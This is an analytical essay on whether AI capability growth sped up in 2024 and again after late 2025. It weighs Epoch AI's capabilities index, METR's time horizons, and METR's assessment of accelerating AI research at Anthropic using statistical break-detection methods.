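Here *n* is the number of observations, SSE the sum of squared errors and *k* the number of parameters, including the break date. A lower BIC is better, and with 18 records each parameter adds 2.9. The BIC is 45.8 for a single line, 21.3 for two lines that meet and 15.7 for two separate lines, so a break improves the score and a break with a jump improves it further. BIC also assumes independent errors, so it has the same weakness with random walks. And adding one to *k* is a small penalty for a break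 date, since the analyst can choose whichever date best fits the data.

Expanding-window cross-validation tests how well a curve predicts instead of how well it fits. The analyst fits each curve to the data up to some date, predicts the scores that came later, adds the next observation, and repeats. A curve with a break that only fits noise should predict badly.

A single line fitted to all eleven ECI records up to GPT-5 (August 2025) predicts the four records of the next six months with a root-mean-square error of 1.8 points. A line fitted only to the six reasoning models among them has an error of 1.4 points. Over the ten months after GPT-5, which contain seven records, the errors are 3.0 and 1.2 points. The two forecasts are hard to tell apart at six months, and only the longer horizon clearly favours a separate line for reasoning models. These figures use the September 2026 edition of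 the index, so a forecaster in 2025 would have had slightly different scores.

Cross-validation on data like these counts one surprise many times, because successive windows overlap. If progress sped up once, in 2024, that one change will worsen the straight line's score in every window that ends before it.

### How quickly could anyone notice an acceleration?

Ho and colleagues tested a version of segmented regression on artificial data before they applied it to real models. In one example, simulated models improve at a steady rate until the start of 2027 and then suddenly improve faster, while benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the old rate. A typical setup has 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. They simulated each model's scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores too close to 0% or 100%. They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, fitted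 two connected lines to the frontier, and declared an acceleration if the second slope was more than a set multiple of the first.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, and a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the speed-up did. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

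The method often raises false alarms. When growth never changed, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the method caught every true acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with an acceleration as without one. On that assumption, an alarm would raise the probability of an acceleration from 20% to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. They call it fairly ad hoc and suggest that methods from time-series statistics would do better.

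Two to three months also looks optimistic for real data. Even since September 2024, when ECI records have been frequent, a new one has come about every seven weeks, so three months contain about two. The slope of a line through two or three records, with errors of a point or more, would be very uncertain.

### The break of April 2024

On real data from 2023 onwards, the same method placed a break in April 2024. Growth was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, or about 8 and 16 ECI points. The ratio is 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so by their rule the method did not detect an acceleration.

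This near miss is weak evidence either way. They chose the threshold of 2 to test whether the method could detect a doubling in slope. A first slope of 0.344 instead of 0.352 would have put the ratio above 2, and the slope estimate is nowhere near that precise. Even a ratio above 2 wouldn't have been much stronger evidence, because the method often produces one when growth is constant. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

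The estimated break in April 2024 is compatible with a change in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so it isn't evidence for an earlier cause. The estimate comes from fitting two connected lines, which can't represent a jump, and a jump moves the estimated break to an earlier date. Epoch AI drew separate trend lines for reasoning models and for other models. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other line. It also rises 7.8 points a year faster, so, extended backwards, the lines meet about seven months earlier, in February 2024. Fitting connected lines therefore tends to place the break around then, even if nothing changed until September.

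### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's study of April 2026, whose eight candidate curves were listed earlier, is the most thorough attempt so far to find out whether progress sped up. It used four measures:

| Measure | Built from | First forecast made from | Sped up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022 | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, in logarithms | Software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
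| Maths index | School, competition and research-level problems | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code | January 2025 | No |

The researchers built the last two indices themselves from results on individual questions, using the same kind of logistic equation that underlies the ECI. Each index required adjustments for peculiarities of its tests. On some WeirdML problems, for example, guessing earns a fair number of points and a perfect score is impossible, so the researchers first rescaled the results to run from the guessing level to the best achievable score.

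Record-setting models cluster in some months, which can distort a growth rate, so the study prepared each measure in four ways. The first kept only the models that set a record on release. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third assigned each day the best score achieved by then, and the fourth drew straight lines between records to get a value for each day. With daily values, a month with three releases carries no more weight than a month with none. The main conclusions held under all four methods.

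The researchers compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. At each step, they used every curve to predict all later scores up to a given horizon, and they ranked the curves by root-mean-square error at six months. They chose six months in advance, as a compromise between forecasting a realistic distance ahead and working with a short data series. To check how fragile the winner was, they dropped one model at a time (or a tenth of the days at a time) and counted a rival curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. They describe this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

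Across the three measures that sped up, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

Hindsight partly explains why the separate lines did better. In June 2024, when the ECI forecasts start, nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models because none had been released. The researchers also included this curve because they already knew that reasoning models had done well. Choosing a grouping after the fact is a kind of search, like choosing a date. In the grouping's favor, it worked on three measures, and it reflects a difference between the models that their developers announced at the time.

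The maths index and the ECI are closely related, though, because they share several benchmarks. METR's horizon is the most independent of the three measures, but it covers only software tasks.

### The measure that did not speed up

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such restrictions. If so, this exception would link the speed-up to the kinds of task that companies train for.

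But this could also be a failure to detect a real change. The index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The first forecast starts in January 2025, four months after the first reasoning models, so none of the forecasts spans the change. On the ECI and METR's horizon, it was the forecasts spanning the change that showed that the straight line predicted poorly. The lack of an acceleration on WeirdML V2 is therefore weaker evidence than the accelerations on the other three.

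### A jump or a steeper slope?

Epoch AI's contrast between 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others depends on a simple rule for sorting models. It counts models up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model as reasoning.

The rule misclassifies a few later models. Kimi K2, released in July 2025 by the Chinese company Moonshot, did not reason at length before answering, and its score of 140.6 would have been a non-reasoning record. Adding it raises the slope of the non-reasoning line from 6.4 to 7.0 points a year, but the contrast remains.

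Excluding GPT-4 matters far more. The four remaining records before September 2024 then rise by 11.5 points a year, not much slower than the 14.2 afterwards. Without GPT-4, a single growth rate of 14.1 points a year with one jump of 3.7 points in September 2024 fits the records almost as well as two separate lines (the sums of squared errors are 15.1 and 14.7) and has the better BIC. On this reading, reasoning models advanced the frontier once, by about three months of progress, and growth has otherwise been steady since early 2024.

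Still, four records in less than four months are a poor basis for estimating the earlier growth rate. They follow eleven months in which no model beat GPT-4, so leaving out GPT-4 and those months removes the slow period from the data. Going back to GPT-3.5 gives a better check. Its later versions score between 113 and 118 on the September index. If the original GPT-3.5 of March 2022 was in that range, the frontier gained 12 to 17 points in the 27 months up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 5 to 8 points a year. This supports a real change in slope, but the change may have begun with the burst of releases in early 2024, before reasoning models.

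### METR's doubling times

METR's doubling times become shorter as the starting date moves forward, from 196 days for models released since 2019 to 89 days for models released since 2024. The speed-up is usually presented this way, which amounts to an informal segmented regression without a correction for searching over break dates. The periods also overlap, since the longer ones include every model released since 2024. A single break, a smooth curve and a slow drift would all produce shorter doubling times for later starting dates.

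Periods that don't overlap give a cleaner comparison. The horizon doubled every 174 days between GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), then every 113 days until Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Growth was thus about 1.5 times as fast in the second period. This is smaller than the ratio of 2.2 between METR's longest and shortest doubling times, but the estimate uses only three models.

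According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report already mentioned a possible acceleration from 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, based on just six models. Later models matched that faster pace. This is better evidence than the same pattern found in hindsight, because METR had named the period before the new results arrived.

The 80% horizon may have followed a different pattern. One commenter on the forum post saw it nearly stagnate after GPT-4, rise rapidly as companies scaled up reasoning training, and return to its earlier slope at a higher level after o3 in April 2025, which would be a level shift. Another commenter noted that the 50% and 80% horizons had previously moved together, so if they now diverge, at least one may be misleading. The first commenter judged the pattern by eye from a chart, and nobody appears to have fitted competing models to the 80% series.

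### The case for constant growth

Every few years a new method has made AI seem to accelerate, but over a longer period these episodes might be small fluctuations around a steady trend. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, provide the best data for this view. They combined results on 8,858 task-dataset pairs into one index of the state of the art, much as a stock index combines share prices. The index rises when a model improves on an existing test or when researchers introduce a new test. It grew exponentially at a roughly constant rate, as did the numbers of AI papers and patents and the strength of chess programs. Even the "AI winters", when funding was scarce and the field seemed stuck, do not stand out in their framework.

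They explain the steadiness with an economic model of research:

*Y* = *A* · *K*^0.2 · *L*^0.8

Output *Y* depends on the stock of computing power *K*, the number of researchers *L* and productivity *A*. The exponent on *K*, 0.2, comes from the share of value added in the research industry that does not go to wages, so it was not tuned to fit AI progress. With this exponent, if computing power doubles every two years and nothing else changes, output doubles only every ten years. That matches the growth of papers and patents over five decades.

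The model can't rule out a change in 2024. The paper appeared in January 2025, and its comparison with the index uses only 14 yearly values. More importantly, the model predicts constant growth only as long as computing power and the number of researchers grow at constant rates. The index and other benchmark measures double every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers. Douglas and Verstyuk think one reason is that AI has taken a growing share of all computing. They cite an estimate that the compute behind leading models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. With an exponent of 0.2, this would double output every 2.5 years, close to what the benchmarks show. Their model therefore allows faster growth when inputs grow faster, and they note that benchmarks and patents have recently picked up.

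The argument holds only as a warning about short samples. Two years of unusually fast growth would hardly be visible in a fifty-year series.

### Steady progress on ordinary office work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) tested 41 language models on realistic written tasks from more than 6,000 job activities in a US government catalogue. Workers with relevant experience rated the results over 60,000 times. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

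For the leading models, success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The researchers fitted a straight line to the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures), which rose by about 0.35 a year. They also estimated each quarter separately, and the line fit those estimates reasonably well.

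We can't use this trend to test for a break in April 2024 because it begins in that quarter. It does cover September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A large jump then should have been visible, but there was none, which suggests that the effect on everyday written work was smaller than on mathematics. However, the quarterly estimates are imprecise, and reasoning models had little opportunity to show their strengths in the survey because every task had to fit into a single prompt, answers were limited to 700 words, and the models could not open files or use software.

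Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This figure isn't comparable with METR's slightly longer doubling time of 89 days, because task length barely affects success in Mertens and colleagues' data. A task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, so doubling the length lowers them by just 0.08, which models gain in under three months. They calculate a much steeper relationship from METR's data, a drop of 1.08 for a tenfold increase. At that slope, the same rate of improvement in log-odds would take about 11 months to double the length. For this reason they prefer to measure progress by success rates. On that measure progress is gradual, with the failure rate halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

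### The S-curve

The hypothesis of Ge and colleagues is consistent with the speed-up. Under this hypothesis, the fast growth since 2024 is the steep middle section of an S-curve and will end when the new technique is exhausted.

Their paper of February 2026 contains two forecasts that are easy to confuse. One is the single sigmoid, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Later models exceeded that ceiling within months, and METR's change of tasks doesn't fully explain why. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 310 minutes, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 431 minutes even without the publicly available tasks. Its horizon falls to about 300 minutes, just under the adjusted ceiling, only if one also applies METR's rough 30% correction for overestimated task lengths.

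The second forecast is harder to dismiss. It splits a model's horizon into a base part and a reasoning part:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base part and the reasoning part both follow sigmoids over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning. When the first reasoning models arrive, the horizon jumps, then grows faster, and eventually levels off as the reasoning sigmoid flattens. The fitted base part was steepest in November 2024, and the reasoning part was projected to be steepest on 6 June 2026. The forecast was projected to diverge from METR's exponential only after about 3 July 2026.

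The height of this plateau can be roughly estimated from METR's old trend, a doubling every seven months, which leads from GPT-5's original 138 minutes in August 2025 to about 7 hours in July 2026. A sigmoid is steepest at half its final height, so if the base part has nearly stopped growing by then, the horizon can at most double from there, to about 14 hours, or 21 hours with the 55% adjustment for METR's new tasks. METR considers its current tasks unreliable above 16 hours, so it would be hard to distinguish such a plateau from continued growth using them. The plateau itself is untested, but the pace so far counts somewhat against the forecast, since in February, Opus 4.6 already reached the level expected for July 2026, even without the public tasks.

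The data also do little to distinguish the two parts. Epoch AI counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a reasoning model. On that classification, the last of the fifteen models without reasoning dates from October 2024, a month before the base part's supposed turning point. All the information about the base part's flattening after that point therefore comes from models in which the two parts are multiplied together. Slower base progress with faster reasoning progress would produce much the same data as faster base progress with slower reasoning progress.

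Ge and colleagues present the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not as a forecast to rely on. Their best argument, that continued growth requires new techniques to keep arriving, doesn't depend on the fitted dates.

### What sped up, and why

A faster rate since 2024 is well supported for mathematics and programming. The ECI covers a wider range of tasks, but in the Epoch AI study all three measures that accelerated were concentrated in these two fields. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The steady trend on office tasks is consistent with this but does not confirm it.

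The cause is less certain. "Reasoning models" is a label for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out long chains of reasoning and use more computation on each answer (inference compute). Because these changes all began at the break, a series with a single break can't be used to separate their effects.

Pairs of closely related models give more direct evidence about the jump. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, released a month earlier, and R1 scores 6.6 points higher in Epoch AI's table. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, and the "thinking" version scores 5.7 points higher than the other. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference is only 1.0, with very wide margins of error. The average of the three differences is 4.4, close to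 the gap of 4.7 between the two trend lines in September 2024. Reasoning therefore seems able to explain the jump without larger models or better data.

These pairs don't explain why growth stayed fast afterwards. A one-off gain of 4 or 5 points would raise the level without changing the slope. The slope becomes steeper only if something keeps adding to the gain, such as ever more reinforcement learning or ever longer reasoning.

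Cost limits how fast both reinforcement learning and inference compute can grow. *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning could grow so quickly because it started from a tiny share of companies' computing budgets. Once it takes up a sizable part, it can grow only as fast as the budget itself. Inference compute faces a similar limit, since someone has to pay for every answer. If either was the main driver, the faster slope should be temporary. To find out which it was, researchers would have to vary them separately, for example by giving old and new models the same compute budget for each answer. If most of the speed-up then disappeared, it came from longer reasoning. Otherwise, better training would be the likelier cause.

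## Whether progress sped up again after late 2025

The case for a second speed-up, after October 2025, depends largely on internal data from one company, Anthropic, whereas anyone can test the public models behind the speed-up of 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, makes this case and concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Epoch AI's frontier of public models shows no such change. Both findings can be right, though only for a short time, if Anthropic started out behind its rivals and was catching up.

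### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of how much Anthropic's staff used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

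In exchange, Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the text. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted about 100 pages and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too.

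METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose when they relied on removed material. It adds that much of this material allowed several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Outsiders can therefore examine the trend in the benchmark index but have to trust METR on the broader judgement. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is unlikely that the team simply found what it was looking for.

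### Fifteen points a year, then twenty-nine

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimates the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With a baseline of 15 points, that interval corresponds to current growth of between 22 and 42 points a year.

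METR's overall judgement is vaguer, and it would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. That caution seems right, because the ratio depends on how one does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis choices, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

One such choice is the date of the break. METR began its work ten months after October 2025, by which time the bend was already visible in the chart. An interval calculated for one fixed date is too narrow if someone picked that date because it looked best, but correcting for a search over dates would probably not remove the acceleration here. On a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 1, which would mean no acceleration, is three to five standard errors below the estimate, depending on which half of the lopsided interval one uses. Andrews's threshold for a search over break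 dates is about three. This calculation assumes that models scatter independently around two straight lines. If they followed a random walk instead, the evidence would be weaker, as it was for 2024.

Errors in the scores around the break matter more, because they shift the growth rates before and after it in opposite directions. If Anthropic's models of autumn 2025 were 3 points better than AECI shows, growth before the break was 17 points a year instead of 15, and growth in the following year was 26 instead of 29. The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5. The error would have to be almost 9 points for the speed-up to disappear. A 3-point error is quite possible, since Epoch AI raised Claude Opus 4 by 3.1 points between two editions of its own index, but it would have to affect most of the models from that period, not just one.

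When METR adds other developers' models, the ratio drops to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with its own past fairer. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. A ratio of 1.4 means five months of extra progress a year, while 1.9 means eleven.

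### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic published its own estimates before METR did. According to thezvi, it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card (the document released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Adding recent internal models brought the estimate to METR's 1.9. These figures share most of their data, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

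*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with the less guarded private version. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

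The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. As Cotra summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

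The estimate of 1.9 has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic could be on either side of 2. The policy also refers to "the fastest sustained rate", which may be higher than the average rate that METR used as its baseline. If Anthropic once sustained 18 points a year, its current rate of 29 would be 1.6 times that.

McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against this policy. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

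### The public frontier did not bend

In November 2026, Epoch AI still described the public frontier as having risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The seven records after GPT-5 (August 2025) were typically only 1.2 points from the earlier line for reasoning models. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, the record would have been about 9 points above that line by June 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6, 8.6 points more than GPT-5 had seven months earlier, which is a pace of about 15 points a year.

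Later revisions of the index could still change this. If a revision raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score by 3 points, the pace over those seven months would be about 20 points a year, a noticeable acceleration but not a doubling.

Anthropic's largest public models up to April 2026 also improved steadily on Epoch AI's scale. From Claude 3 Opus (126.5, March 2024) to Claude Opus 4 (143.0, May 2025), scores rose 13.6 points a year, close to the 15 that AECI gives for roughly the same period. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.7 (about 156, April 2026), they rose about 14 points a year. If growth had switched from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025, Opus 4.7 should have scored about 21 points higher than Opus 4, but it scored only about 13 higher. A comparison of three models can't rule out slow growth in the summer of 2025 followed by faster growth that winter. Still, it suggests that much of the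 extra growth in AECI up to spring 2026 came from something other than the Opus models.

Catching up can explain only part of the difference between Anthropic's pace and the frontier's. In spring 2025, Claude Opus 4 was 4 points behind OpenAI's o3. If Anthropic grew by 29 points a year while the frontier grew by 14, it would close that gap in just over three months. If it was still 4 points behind in October 2025 and kept growing at that pace, it would have been 11 points above the old frontier trend a year later, so the frontier itself would have risen above that trend.

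Unreleased models could hide some of that lead, but apparently not much. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found two of the internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or six weeks of growth at the frontier's usual pace. Unless the newest internal model is much further ahead, AECI and Epoch AI's index must differ in what they measure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, suggests a possible reason. Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests.

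### One large model or a faster pace

Claude Mythos Preview, a model in a class above Opus, appeared in early 2026. As the title of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* indicates, it was about six months ahead of the trend. At 15 points a year, that is 7 or 8 points more than expected.

A larger model is an obvious explanation. Ho and colleagues estimated a slope of 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, such a gain would take about six times as much training compute as the trend implied. The article's guess is that Anthropic used around 10^27 FLOP for Mythos. That is roughly on the industry's long-run trend, though it may have been above Anthropic's own. If it was, the jump may be temporary, according to the article, and later models may return to a slower pace that could still be faster than before.

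METR had access to the compute figures and disagrees about the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not produce the acceleration. This is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic began to scale up faster, but weaker evidence against a one-off jump, because a company can reserve compute for one very large model while its total compute grows at the usual rate.

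The unreleased models are a better test, since they came after Mythos Preview. The Indian Express lists three that Anthropic finished training in 2026, Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. If Mythos had been a single jump, these models should have followed a higher line parallel to the old one. thezvi thinks the public models alone could support the single-jump explanation, which he had always doubted, but that the internal models contradict it.

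dprkay's version is in between. With the mid-sized Sonnet models left out, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the points well. He reads METR's assessment as a rebuttal of a jump alone, and his own fit doesn't revive that reading, since it needs a steeper slope as well. But it has more freedom than a single bend, and with so few models after the jump, a good fit is easy to get.

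The history of the estimates is also some evidence against a jump alone. If capabilities had jumped once, by 14 points in early 2026, and grown by 15 points a year before and after, average growth since October 2025 would be 43 points a year after six months, 29 after twelve and 22 after twenty-four. The ratio would move closer to 1 with each new model. Instead, the published ratios rose from "at least 1.5" to 1.7 and then 1.9 in the autumn of 2026. The methods may have changed between system cards, so this is only a hint.

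How the chart dates internal models could also matter. If it dates public models by their release and internal ones by the end of their training, and Anthropic usually releases a model two months after training ends, then at 15 points a year the internal models would appear 2.5 points too high for their dates. Over one year, this would make a constant rate look like a ratio of about 1.2. That could explain a small part of the 1.9, or a good part of the 1.4.

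Models released over the next year should make it possible to distinguish between the readings. The table shows how far Anthropic's best AECI score would rise from its October 2026 level if the earlier slope was 15 points a year.

| | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old slope | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| A jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep | 6 | 12 | 24 |
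| A slope 1.9 times as steep, no jump | 7 | 15 | 29 |

If AECI scores scatter around their trend about as much as Epoch AI's records do, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The first and last rows would then be hard to tell apart after three months but easy after six. Telling the two lower rows apart would take about a year. Another very large model would make the results harder to interpret, because yearly jumps add up to a steeper slope. Measurement may also get worse in the meantime. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

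### An old speed-up that reached Anthropic late

Anthropic's faster pace could be real without being new to the industry. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), written after METR's assessment, splits the public ECI scores by company. In that breakdown, the 2024 speed-up is mostly OpenAI's, and OpenAI then led the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024 but one of about the same size in late 2025. nostalgebraist sees it in the public scores, without using AECI or internal models.

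On this view, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the frontier's pace has not doubled a second time. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024, and asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause.

This explains the slow baseline and why the ratio falls when METR adds other developers. It also fits Naam's observation, drawn from the public record in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. But the timing fits less well, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. The explanation requires a long delay between Anthropic's first use of the technique and its large-scale use, and only Anthropic's internal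 data could show whether there was one. It also predicts that Anthropic's pace would be faster than OpenAI's, since nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic had the steeper slope both before and after its break, but copying a rival's method would not obviously put a company ahead.

The capability frontier could speed up soon even if no company's rate of progress changes, because a faster-improving company could overtake the leader. Combined revenue has already sped up in a similar way. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. OpenAI's revenue had been growing steadily by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of 10, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger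 part of it. The capability frontier would change more abruptly, because it depends only on the leader and would take on the faster company's slope once that company was ahead.

TasteVal, an evaluation from October 2026, places a break at OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which suggests that the late-2025 break was not just Anthropic's turn to adopt an old technique. It expresses improvement as a compute multiplier, the factor by which compute would have to grow to have the same effect. The multiplier's doubling time fell from 14.0 months before the break to 3.0 months after it (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Even at 5.0 months, the later pace would be 2.8 times the earlier one.

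Such a large change on one evaluation, with no comparable change in the public ECI, suggests that any second speed-up was concentrated in particular skills. The analysis used 3,000 resampled series to estimate how much the result depends on chance in the data. This resampling accounts for the choice of GPT-5.2 as the break only if the analysis re-estimated the break date for each series.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

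METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but calls this figure substantially uncertain. Growth rose by 14 points a year, and 80% of that increase is about 11 points. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be gaining about 18 points a year without AI's help, only 1.2 times its earlier rate.

The guess applies to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If so, either those causes faded as AI's contribution grew, leaving the slope about the same, or growth has been rising within the year and a single line for the whole period hides it. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently. If AI's contribution is growing, the slope should keep getting steeper, whereas the late adoption of reasoning training should change it only once. If a single line still fits models from October 2025 onwards after another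 year, that would favour late adoption.

Staff surveys are METR's most vivid evidence but also the hardest to interpret. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, up from about 6 times with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures come partly from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service. People may count tasks they would never have attempted without AI, and faster work on one step may only leave more work waiting at the next. If the answers are even roughly right, a twelvefold gain in personal output goes with a twofold gain in progress, so another doubling of output would not be a reason to expect progress to double.

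Naam cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who conclude that a large part of the speed-up probably reflects faster growth in inputs such as spending. They do not determine how much of the speed-up came from AI. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only the growth of training compute as an explanation, because spending also pays for researchers and experiments. METR saw headcount data too, but Anthropic's redactions make it impossible to check how much weight METR gave that data.

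METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely. It expected diminishing returns, so doubling the pace would take a remarkable increase in some input other than training compute. AI labour could be that input. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

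### Easily checked tasks and ordinary research

AECI mostly measures tasks whose results a program or another model can grade. METR limits its conclusion to such "well-specified tasks" and gives this focus as one reason it may be overstating the acceleration. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report the same caveat about "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. AECI also covered mostly checkable tasks before October 2025, so this focus can't by itself explain a change in slope. It could explain one if Anthropic trained its models more intensively on such tasks from late 2025.

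METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also mentions evidence that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Model 2 may be an example. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, but scored 62.8% against Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and neglected its general skills. However, the earlier Mythos Preview also beat Mythos 5 on this test, with 54.8%, so newer models don't always score higher on it.

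Naam's main objection is that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Using data published by Google and OpenAI, he estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Time horizons derived from ECI scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

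A constant gap of this kind would affect the level of capability but not its growth. As a rule of thumb, 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling, so a 33-fold gap equals about 25 points, or just under two years of frontier growth.

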